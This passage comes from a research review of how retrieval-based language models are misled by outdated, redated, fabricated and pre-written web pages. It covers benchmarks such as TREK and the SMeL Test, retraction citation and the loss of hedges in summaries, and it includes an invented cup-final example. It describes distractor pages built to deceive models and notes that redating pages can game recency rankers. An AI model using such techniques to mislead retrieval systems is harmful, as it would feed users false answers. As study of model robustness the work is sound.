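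Hu and colleagues compared the dates and found that a system could do well on both benchmarks by always choosing the newest document. Such a system would not need to check whether the document answered the question or came from a reliable site, and it would fail as soon as someone republished an old claim.

Models don't consistently follow even a simple instruction to prefer the most current information. Ouyang and colleagues gave models this instruction, along with the current date and the date of each passage. The researchers scored answers by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, with "don't know" counting as zero. Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.1 with the correct passage and an irrelevant one, but 73.0 when an outdated passage replaced the irrelevant one.

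The order of the two passages mattered as much as their dates. Llama's score rose to 83.9 with the newer passage first and fell to 61.0 with the newer passage last. Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, scoring 7.8 with the newer passage first and 61.5 with it last. Qwen seems to have relied mainly on whichever passage came last.

Applying the rule in the search engine has a drawback too. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent pages, the chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of finding the current document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

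### Four mixtures of misleading pages

For the controlled part of TREK, Hu and colleagues kept the same 144 questions and gave models fixed sets of pages. Every set contained the gold pages, along with up to 20 distractors of four kinds. Their example concerns the record for the most Album of the Year awards:

- An outdated page, correct until February 2024, has Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied on four wins.
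- A near miss answers a slightly different question. It reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is true but leaves out everyone else who can share the award. The researchers preferred near misses that were newer than the gold page.
- A republished page is an outdated one with a new date. Software changed the date and assigned the page to an invented site, but left the old claim about the tie as it was.
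- A fabricated page is a copy of part of the gold page with the answer changed, so that John Hanes now holds the record with six wins.

The outdated pages and near misses are real web pages. The republished and fabricated ones imitate things that happen on the web, such as publishers updating a page's date without changing its text.

The researchers tested three models without live search. The table gives their accuracy, with the change from gold pages alone in percentage points.

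| Pages in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Gold and outdated pages | 64.6% (−6.3) | 63.9% (−6.3) | 56.8% (−7.5) |
| Gold pages, outdated pages and near misses | 55.6% (−15.3) | 61.8% (−8.3) | 51.4% (−12.8) |
| The same mixture with republished and fabricated pages, addresses shown | 43.1% (−27.8) | 43.1% (−27.1) | 34.8% (−29.5) |
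| The same pages, addresses hidden | 34.0% (−36.8) | 34.7% (−35.4) | 28.6% (−35.7) |

Every mixture was meant to contain 20 distractors, so the kind of page seems to matter more than the number. In a separate check on 64 questions, GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 outdated pages as with five, and changing the position of the gold page made no significant difference. Older models did much worse with long prompts. On LongSeal, with the gold page placed first, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30.

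Passages that are nearly right do harm because they offer a competing answer. In HoH, adding passages that were merely on the same subject hardly affected Llama-3.1-70B. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the effect of misleading documents also depends heavily on the questions. Its hardest distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on SealQA only from 65.6% to 64.0%. On MultihopRAG, where questions require facts from several documents, they lowered it from 84.0% to 33.0%.

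The wording of TREK's prompt may exaggerate the differences between the mixtures. It warned models that several documents would give conflicting values and told them to find the latest one that still held, "using the document dates to order them". That instruction works very well when all the distractors are outdated, but it leads the model towards false pages when some have false new dates. The 6.3-point loss may therefore be smaller than an ordinary prompt would produce, and part of the 27.8-point loss may come from models following the instruction. But the instruction can't explain the whole difference. One of the paper's alternative methods used prompts without it, and GPT-5.4-mini still lost 8.3 points with outdated pages and 35.4 with false pages and visible addresses.

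Hiding the addresses may also have made some questions nearly unanswerable. A SealQA question has one gold page, which could appear alongside five republished pages with later dates and five near-copies containing a false answer. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions fell from 39.1% to 21.9% when the addresses were hidden. Two people checked 30 questions from the whole set and identified the correct answer every time, but Hu and colleagues accept that other questions may be ambiguous.

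This part of the test left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because each would have cost nearly $900 to run. The live test shows that GPT-5.4 can be distracted, but not how much each kind of page would reduce its performance.

### Swapping dates and addresses

To test how much models rely on dates and web addresses, Hu and colleagues swapped them between pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when they swapped the dates of gold and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the addresses of gold and false pages. The address swap made a true report appear to come from an invented site with a name like "totally real news" and gave the false report a genuine address.

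The researchers conclude that models judge evidence by surface signals rather than content. This is a little harsh, since a careful person would also distrust a site with that name and believe the later of two reports, particularly when told to put them in date order. Still, the losses show that correct text often doesn't outweigh a false label.

Swapping addresses caused the larger loss, but the two swaps used different mixtures of pages and the site names were absurd, so the result doesn't show that models generally give more weight to sources than to dates. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found the reverse in Gemma and Qwen3 models, which used recency more consistently than stated reliability to settle conflicts. These models also tended to do better when the most recent source came later in the prompt.

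Even an irrelevant date can change a model's answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia article, each with its correct revision date, and asked about a particular day. They also gave each version a collection date, the day someone supposedly downloaded it. A model should ignore this date, because downloading an old version doesn't update it.

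In one example, the older version of an article has the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer version has him at the Boston Bruins. The question asks about 16 July 2025, when the newer version was correct. The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates. Across 595 articles, five open models lost 37.6 to 51.4 points when the older version had the date that matched the question. On a separate set of 128 articles, the models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points when told not to choose by collection date.

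Letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are newer than any model in TREK, lost at most 2.3 points on the same 128 articles. Date swaps also had much smaller effects on the open models when both dates were months after the question.

The newest models may therefore be better at ignoring an irrelevant date. But Oh and colleagues always left the true revision dates in the prompt, so a model could check them. A republished page has only its false date, and nobody appears to have tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 on such a page.

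### Filtering the pages before answering

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the damage. The most successful was filtering, in which the model first reads all the pages and discards those that are irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy, then answers from the rest.

| Distractors alongside the gold pages | GPT-5.4-mini, direct | GPT-5.4-mini, filtered | Qwen3.8-27B, direct | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered |
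|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.6% |
| Outdated and near misses | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Republished and fabricated added, addresses shown | 43.1% | 57.6% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Republished and fabricated added, addresses hidden | 34.0% | 43.1% | 34.7% | 43.1% |

Filtering recovered about half of the lost accuracy when false pages were present and their addresses were visible. It slightly lowered accuracy on the mixture of outdated pages and near misses, probably because the model sometimes discarded a gold page. The paper reports conflicting figures for GLM-4.7-Flash with false pages and visible addresses. In the main results, filtering lowers accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, but the appendix gives the filtered accuracy as 41.4%, so the GLM results don't establish whether filtering harms weaker models.

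The researchers take the gains as a sign that models have knowledge about evidence that they don't use when answering. A difference between the prompts may explain part of the gain more simply. The filtering prompt told models to remove untrustworthy information, while the direct prompt asked them only about dates and relevance. A single prompt that also mentioned reliability might have produced some of the same improvement.

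Filtering also makes a model act on its own judgement of a page, by removing pages the model rejects. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested could label a statement superseded and still follow it.

Another method ranked the pages by relevance and date and kept the top ten. It multiplied each page's relevance score by a weight for its age:

w = 2^(−(Δ/365)²)

Here Δ is the number of days from the page's date to the end of the year in question. For a question about 2026, a gold page from 1 January has a weight of about 0.50, while an old page republished on 1 December has a weight of about 0.99. The gold page therefore has to be almost twice as relevant to rank above the old one. With false pages present and addresses shown, this method lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 40.3% and Qwen's from 43.1% to 36.8%.

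The third method had the model list each page's answer, evidence, date and source before comparing them. It brought no consistent improvement.

### An outdated page alone and beside the current one

In TREK, up to 20 outdated pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 6.3 points. But in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a single outdated statement led GPT-5.5 to change 89% of its correct medical answers.

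Some of the difference arises because Ahmed and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, while Hu and colleagues counted all questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 102 of the 144 questions correctly from the gold pages and 93 when the outdated pages were added, a net loss of about 9% of its correct answers, which is still far below 89%.

This is probably mainly because TREK always includes the gold page, so a model that also gets an outdated page can detect the conflict and compare dates. A model given only the outdated page has to override it using what it learned about the change in training.

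Ouyang and colleagues found that models did well when the search returned the current passage, and noticeably worse when it also returned an outdated one. When the search returned only the outdated passage, the models often gave confident wrong answers. They did better when it returned neither, because they were more likely to reply that they didn't know.

Llama-3.1-70B was tested in both HoH and the single-document experiment, so the age of the models can't explain the whole contrast. In HoH, it answered wrongly about 10% of the time when given both the current passage and an outdated one. In the single-document experiment, it lost 91% of its correct medical answers when given only outdated advice and told to follow it. But the questions and instructions also differed. TREK and HoH both told models to look for the latest information, while the strongest prompt in the single-document experiment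 told them to obey the document. Even without that instruction, two small models lost about a third of their correct medical answers when given one outdated statement.

Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by giving a model TREK's outdated pages with and without the gold page, under the same prompt, and counting how many correct answers it lost each time. Neither paper reports this test.

An assistant can compare the pages only if its search finds the current one. Just after Estmere's win, the search might return only outdated pages that agree Harwick holds the title.

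## Whether models can tell a forecast or a draft from a report

If a search returns only a preview or a leaked draft, no other page contradicts it, and the system has to work out from that page alone what kind of statement it contains. This takes three abilities, which researchers have mostly tested separately. Suppose the page contains the sentence "Harwick could win the final on Sunday". The first ability is labelling the sentence as a forecast when asked. The second is using that label, so that the model doesn't name Harwick when asked who won. The third is keeping the hedge, a word such as "could" that weakens a claim, so that the model writes "could win" in its summary and not "won".

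A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, found that some models labelled medical advice as superseded and then followed it.

### How certain a text makes an event

Linguists were studying the labelling problem long before chatbots. They call it event factuality, meaning whether a text affirms or denies an event, and how certainly. "Estmere won" affirms the win with certainty, "Estmere did not win" denies it with certainty, and "Estmere may win" leaves it possible. Saurí and Pustejovsky's FactBank (2009) was an early collection of newswire texts labelled this way. According to *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), the labels also record perspective, or whose view of the event the text gives.

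Perspective matters because journalists often report what other people say. A journalist who writes "Estmere's coach said his striker had recovered" states as fact that the coach said this, but doesn't commit to whether the striker has recovered. In FactBank's terms, the recovery is true according to the coach and unknown according to the writer.

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, tested seven language models on FactBank without training them for the task. The models had to identify whose view each sentence gave and how certain that person was of each event. They did better when a specialised program found the events first. In that set-up, the best F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, were 78.9 out of 100 for the writer's own view and only 25.3 for the views of people mentioned in the text.

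The second score makes the labelling look worse than it was, because naming the wrong source or missing an event also counted as an error. Of the 326 errors that the researchers sorted for the best model, DeepSeek R1, only 53 were wrong labels, but in many of those the model labelled a future or uncertain event true or probable. "Mary offered to buy an apple", for example, doesn't establish that she bought one. Another 123 errors involved the source, and often the model had named the writer instead of the person quoted. An assistant that did this with a pundit's forecast would present it as the newspaper's own claim. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

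Words that express how likely something is can also be tricky. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests models on inferences from words such as "probably", notes that "Bob must be home early" expresses certainty, while "Bob might be home early" expresses only a chance.

Uncertain events are also rare in ordinary text. MAVEN-Fact, a larger collection from 2024, has labels for more than 112,000 events. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) counted 73,939 event mentions in the collection's training set and found that 71,274 were labelled certain. The texts denied only 2.1% of those. A program that labelled every event "happened" would therefore be right about 94% of the time but miss every forecast, so high overall accuracy on such a collection is weak evidence that a model handles previews correctly.

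Labelling a whole set of search results is harder than labelling a sentence. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, trained annotators read about nine search results for each of 458 questions, then sorted the questions into the benchmark's five categories of conflict. Given the same results and the category definitions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right category 65.3% of the time and GPT-4o 59.2%, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

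The annotators could also choose "Other" for a conflict that fitted none of the categories, but they never did. However, the questions came from collections about changing facts, ambiguous wording and disputed opinions, and probably few of them concerned an upcoming event, so forecasts and drafts may still cause problems of their own.

### Knowing that a source is fiction and repeating it anyway

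Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured whether models act on what they know about a source. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could know the answers from training. GPT-4o wrote documents about these subjects in styles ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to anonymous conspiracy tracts, each with a matching web address. In one short story with a fanfiction.net address, a mother recalls that an agency has a "staggering $9.5 billion annual budget", while the encyclopedia article gives the figure as $11 billion.

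In the first task, the models answered a question when only an unreliable document had an answer. In the second, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the third, the models wrote a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The prompts included instructions to disregard untrustworthy sources and, in the first task, to reply "I don't know" if they had no better source. The table gives the error rates for fan fiction, with Britannica as the reliable source.

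| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction has an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Britannica contradicts the fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 could evidently tell a short story from an encyclopedia, because it chose the encyclopedia's figure nearly every time the two disagreed. But it used the story's figure when it had no other source. Before an event, a leaked draft is usually the only source available, as the story was here.

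The first task counted any reply other than a refusal as an error. A model that answered "a fan fiction story gives the figure as $9.5 billion" would probably have failed, although that answer would not have misled a reader.

In one summary task, Gemini correctly labelled a document as fan fiction but later relied on it anyway. Its early reasoning included the points that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that the document should be used with caution. Its first draft mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, which only the story had suggested, and its final summary gave the programme's name from the story. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common failure for Gemini, which was still the best of the models at this task.

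Real articles gave similar results. The researchers paired 413 Reuters reports with articles on the same news from unreliable sites, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as a different colour for someone's shirt. GPT-4o gave the wrong answer or none for 28.8% of the pairs. Gemini often declined to answer because the documents disagreed, even while explaining that the Reuters one was more trustworthy.

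In 2024, Chiang and Lee asked the related question of whether a web page's metadata and appearance affect a model's reasoning. Ahdritz and Kleiman left outdated pages for future work. Fan fiction is the closest thing in their test to a speculative page, because its author never meant it as a report.

### What a correct label adds

Models handle conflicting search results better when they are correctly told the type of conflict, though this helps less with facts than with opinions. When *DRAGged into Conflicts* gave models the annotators' category along with the search results, the models handled the conflict in the recommended way 24 percentage points more often on average. The gain was 9 points when they had to predict the category themselves before answering.

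Most of the improvement for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, came from questions on which opinions or research findings conflict. It gave a balanced answer to these 36.2% of the time without the label and 87.9% with it. On questions with outdated or false pages, the rate rose only from 74.2% to 80.3%, a difference of about four questions. The share of answers that contained the correct fact hardly changed. A label such as "forecast" might do more, since it would affect whether there is an answer to give, but the benchmark has no such label.

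Hedges in the sentence itself also have some effect. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded each of 3,462 false statements in 19 ways and gave them to 18 open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. After a sentence such as "The capital of France might be London", they asked the model whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted the claim as accepted only if the model answered no for Paris and yes for London.

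On average across the models, formal language and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms, while "might be" and "My brother believes" were among the least. Even in draft, an obituary or match report is formal, has no hedges and quotes people in authority, so it has the features that made text most persuasive to the models. The comparison is loose, because the models' training data included the capital of France but could not include the result of a match that nobody had played.

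Hedged material can still mislead models. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news sometimes made models' forecasts worse, and lists "rumour anchoring" (relying too heavily on a rumour) as one of the reasons.

### Retracted papers, where the label is on the page

Forecasts and drafts often have no clear label once software has extracted the text, but retracted scientific papers usually have one, because the journal normally adds a notice and puts "RETRACTED:" before the title. Retracted papers therefore show how models handle an explicit change of status.

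Without search, models rarely identify retracted papers as retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models identified between 12% and 18% of them as retracted. When they answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that nothing in the text indicated a retraction, so they seem to have checked the text for a retraction label instead of recalling the case.

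Thelwall's comparison set of valid papers accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". Three models read the full text of each, and eight of the nine answers were correct. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that a model asked directly about a visible label will usually find it. The models wrongly called a valid paper retracted in only about one answer in 900.

Models do worse when they aren't asked directly whether a paper has been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate 217 papers 30 times each. Journals had retracted the papers or the papers had drawn serious concerns, but none of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned this.

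Assistants with search should be able to find a retraction notice, but they don't reliably do so. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in the summer of 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the subject, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the retracted paper, and asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. Their questions gave the paper's title without the word "RETRACTED".

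| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers cited without a warning in the overview or list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

SciSpace and the two other tools made for researchers never got all five answers right. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on databases that are updated too rarely. Copilot's low figure in the last column may reflect a failure to find the retracted papers rather than caution about citing them.

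*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which paper had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about half of the 93, with an explanation and a warning. DeepSeek invented references in 82 of its answers, so its use of only one retracted paper doesn't show that it was safer.

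*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the retracted papers a system relies on without warning the reader:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / max(1, all papers cited as support)

An answer that cites 20 papers in support scores 0.95 if one of them has been retracted and the answer doesn't say so, and 1 if it discusses that paper as retracted. On most subjects even a careless system would score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, so the score is useful only on subjects where retractions are common. The same calculation would work for forecasts and drafts if someone labelled them first.

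### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

Even a model that understands a hedge may drop it when it rewrites the text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the change in certainty between an original text x and a model's version y as

δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(x)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. If δ is positive, the model has made the claim more certain. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewritten texts for which δ is not zero.

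GPT-5.4-mini judged which of the two texts sounded more certain, because there was no reliable way to measure certainty directly. People don't agree closely on this, but in a check with 129 people, the model's judgements were nearer to the average opinion than a typical person's were. The percentages are best read as approximate.

In one task, models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers as if for The New York Times. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

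| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Gemini made half of the findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Among the smaller models, Claude and Gemini tended to replace the scientists' cautious verbs with phrases such as "researchers discovered". Journalists do this too, but by the same measure, only 23.9% of published news versions of the findings showed a change. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the journalists had read more than one sentence.

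Summaries of whole abstracts changed the certainty of fewer claims, between 15% and 25%, but increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. Summarising abstracts is closer to what an AI search product does, although Belem and colleagues had not checked their measure against human judgements for this task.

Errors can also build up when a text passes through several models, such as when one model trims a web page and another writes the answer. When a small Claude model repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports, 20% of sentences had become more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. But with scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first paraphrase. It isn't clear which pattern news would follow.

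Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied the scope of claims rather than their certainty. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They counted a summary as too broad if it turned a result about particular patients into a general rule, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts were too broad when the original was not.

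| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude worse. Across the models tested with that prompt, it nearly doubled the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by human experts for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors.

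The change of tense is the most relevant to web search. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. The present tense overstates how widely the medical finding applies. If a fact changes over time, the same edit can turn an accurate statement on a page into a false answer. For example, after Estmere's win, "Harwick held the cup in 2025" is still true, but "Harwick holds the cup" is false.

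The two studies had different results for two remedies. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced distortion in news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9% on average. Even the more general instructions helped, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy made the problem worse. The other remedy was lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Setting it to zero made broad conclusions much less likely in Peters and Chin-Yee's test but made distortion more common in Belem and colleagues'. The studies used different models and measures, so a developer would have to test both remedies on their own product.

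Neither study used summaries of news articles, and no published test seems to measure how often models drop hedges when they summarize news. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges more than formal ones. If this holds elsewhere, a fan's "I reckon Harwick will win" is more likely to lose its hedge than a newspaper's "Harwick may win". Apple's false summary about Luke Littler shows that the error happens with news alerts, but one case doesn't show how often it happens.

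### One cup final on four pages

The cup final between Harwick and Estmere on Sunday 14 June 2026 shows how a careful reader could tell these pages apart. The local newspaper's website publishes four pages about the match. The second is an embargoed draft, which the newspaper meant to hold back until a set time but publishes by mistake.

| Page | Published | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Thursday 11 June | "Harwick could win the cup for a second year running when they meet Estmere on Sunday." |
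| Embargoed draft | Friday 12 June | "Harwick won the final on Sunday night in front of a full stadium, beating Estmere X–X." |
| Report | Sunday 14 June | "Estmere beat Harwick 1–0 in Sunday's final. 'I closed my eyes and hit it,' said Tessa Holm, who scored in the 88th minute." |
| Correction | Monday 15 June | "On Friday this page named Harwick as the winners in error. Estmere won the final." |

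Tense and hedges distinguish a preview from a report, because a phrase like "could win" shows that the result is still uncertain. They don't help with a draft written in advance, since it uses the past tense without hedges, just as a report does.

Placeholders for the missing score show that the page is a draft. A summary removes this clue if it drops the unfinished half of the sentence and keeps only "Harwick won the final on Sunday night".

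The report quotes a named witness who describes a particular moment, while the draft mentions only a full stadium, which anyone could have predicted from ticket sales. But many reports are short and quote nobody, so the lack of a witness is weak evidence that a page is a draft.

The correction repeats the false result to withdraw it, so a model has to recognise that the newspaper is describing its own earlier claim and now rejects it. A summary that left out the words "in error" would present the false result as true.

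The draft appeared two days before the match, so comparing the event date with the publication date should show that the page is a draft. But the draft gives the day of the match as "Sunday", as news reports do, and a system that reads the page on Friday could take this to mean the previous Sunday, 7 June. The match would then seem to have taken place before the page was published. To avoid this error, the system needs the date of the final from another source, such as a fixture list.

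### When the text cannot decide

Suppose the reporter also guesses a score of 2–1 and gets a quotation from Harwick's chairman in advance, to use if the team wins. The draft now reads: "Harwick won the final 2–1 on Sunday night in front of a full stadium. 'This is for the whole town,' said the chairman, Alan Pryce."

If a newspaper drafts a report on Friday saying Harwick won 2–1, and Harwick then do win 2–1, the newspaper will publish the same words on Sunday as a true report. A program that has only the words must label them the same way on both days, so it will be wrong on one of them. A larger model or more training wouldn't change this, because the words are identical.

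Such a program can do no better than to choose whichever kind of page is more common. If one in 10,000 texts like this is a leaked draft, a program that calls them all reports is right 99.99% of the time but misses every draft. A program that labels more of them as drafts will reject true reports. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) similarly found that models, when asked, called invented news articles fabricated, but also said this of nearly half the genuine ones.

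The missing evidence has to come from outside the text. For the chairman's quotation, the publication date and the date of the final are enough. They aren't enough if the newspaper publishes the wrong draft after the match, as Mail Online did after the Amanda Knox verdict, because a correct report would also be dated after the match. Only another report can then reveal the error. An obituary is harder still to check, because a death has no scheduled date to compare with the publication date.

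### No benchmark of pre-written pages

No published benchmark appears to test pre-written pages directly. FactBank uses published news, in which a past-tense sentence nearly always describes something that happened. The SMeL Test comes close with fan fiction, but the models it tested could recognise the source from the web address. Models can't identify a leaked draft this way because it has a real newspaper's address.

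*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) also tested a related skill, finding false claims in news stories. GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM, wrote 92 stories containing false claims, from prompts such as one about the late basketball player Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. Some of the stories described upcoming events but gave the wrong time, place or participants. When models checked the claims, they could not decide whether many of them were true. But finding false statements is different from recognising a draft, whose statements may all turn out to be true.

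Researchers could build a direct test from past contests. For each contest, they would need a preview, a finished draft for every possible winner, and the published report. They could give a model one of these pages with a date before or after the event, then ask it to identify the type of page, say who had won, and summarise the page in one sentence. Because all three answers would concern the same page, the results would show whether a model that recognised a draft still relied on it. The drafts would have to be good, because a draft full of gaps would test only whether the model notices them.

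## Systems that record when a statement stopped being true

A page's wording often doesn't reveal whether its claims still hold, so developers have built systems that look beyond the wording. Some rely on the page's date, others record which statements have replaced which, and others change how the model writes its answer. Developers designed most of these systems to handle outdated pages, and some of their fixes increase the risk of error from pre-written ones.

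### Ranking newer pages higher

The simplest repair adds a bonus for recent pages to the search score. For example:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 2^(−age in days / 365)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a page matches a question, such as "Who holds the cup?" The bonus halves with each year of age.

| Page | Similarity | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current page | 0.80 | 30 days | 0.84 |
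| Outdated page | 0.90 | 1,460 days | 0.65 |
| The same outdated page, redated to today | 0.90 | 0 days | 0.93 |

The current page ranks first although it matches the question less closely. But if the publisher of the outdated page changes that page's date to today, the outdated page ranks first with the same text. The formula requires the age of the statement to work correctly, but the date provides only the age that the publisher reports.

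The result also depends on how quickly the bonus shrinks. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) uses the same weights but halves the bonus every 14 days. With that setting, the outdated page in the example would score higher, by 0.630 to 0.628, because a page from last month would already have lost most of its bonus.

Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software security flaws. For five questions about the latest flaws of a particular type, ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. The formula did so for two questions, and for three when recency had 70% of the weight, but that heavier weight cut the share of top-ten results on the right subject from 84% to 68%. For one question, the newest relevant description ranked 2,173rd by similarity, so a system that re-ranked only the best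 50 matches would have missed it. Five questions are too few to choose the best settings, but the partial benefit fits the modest gains that Ahmed and colleagues got from re-ranking by date.

A language model that re-ranks search results may already favor newer pages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) put invented publication dates in front of passages without otherwise changing the text. In one test, a model chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. Llama-3-8B switched its choice for 25% of pairs on average, and Qwen2.5-72B for 9%.

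In a second test, seven models each ranked 100 passages. The researchers gave the oldest dates to the passages at the top and the newest to those at the bottom, then had the models rank them again. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places.

These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so even a random reshuffle would have moved newer dates into it. Neither test included a run in which every passage had the same date, which would have shown how much the extra text alone changed the choices. If the bias is real, a site that redates old pages could benefit from both the recency formula and the re-ranker.

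### How MemStrata retires an old statement

A supersession record stores each fact with the period in which it applied, and marks the end of that period when a new value arrives. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, a memory system for AI assistants that works this way. Yadav's company builds MemStrata.

Suppose MemStrata reads "Harwick hold the cup" in 2025 and "Estmere hold the cup" in June 2026.

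1. It splits the first sentence into a subject (the cup), a relation (holder) and a value (Harwick), and opens a row for them in its ledger.
2. When the second sentence arrives, it splits that one too and looks for an open row with the same subject and relation.
3. It finds the Harwick row, which has a different value. It closes that row with an end date, links it to its replacement and opens a row for Estmere.
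4. When a user asks who holds the cup, it searches only the open rows and gives the model the original sentence about Estmere.

If the second sentence had also named Harwick, MemStrata would have treated it as a repeat. The closed row stays in the ledger, so the system could in principle answer who held the cup the previous winter, but Yadav did not test this.

The rule ignores how similar the two sentences are because a contradiction can be as similar to the original as a restatement is. Among 98 labelled pairs of statements, average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements. Replacing "Harwick" with "Estmere" can contradict a statement by changing one word, while a paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning.

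Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of 20 to 30 questions about software facts that had changed, such as a timeout raised from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. The table shows how often the model gave the old value when it had to answer.

| Type of fact | Ordinary retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Names in program code | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration values | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 15% | 0% |
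| Details of programming interfaces | 35% | 0% |

MemStrata took about 2.1 seconds to search, the same as ordinary retrieval, because it compares facts when it stores them. Systems that had a second language model re-rank or check the results took 16 to 18 seconds.

The test suited MemStrata well. The old and new statements differed only in the value, and only their order of arrival showed which was current. MemStrata used that order, but ordinary retrieval had no access to it. The sentences also followed simple templates, and the rule worked on about 97% of them. On messier natural text, which news reports more closely resemble, extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time. Hiding replaced statements from the model also helped in *MemTxn* (2026), which reduced stale answers by 16 to 38 percentage points across five models.

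### When the order or the dates are wrong

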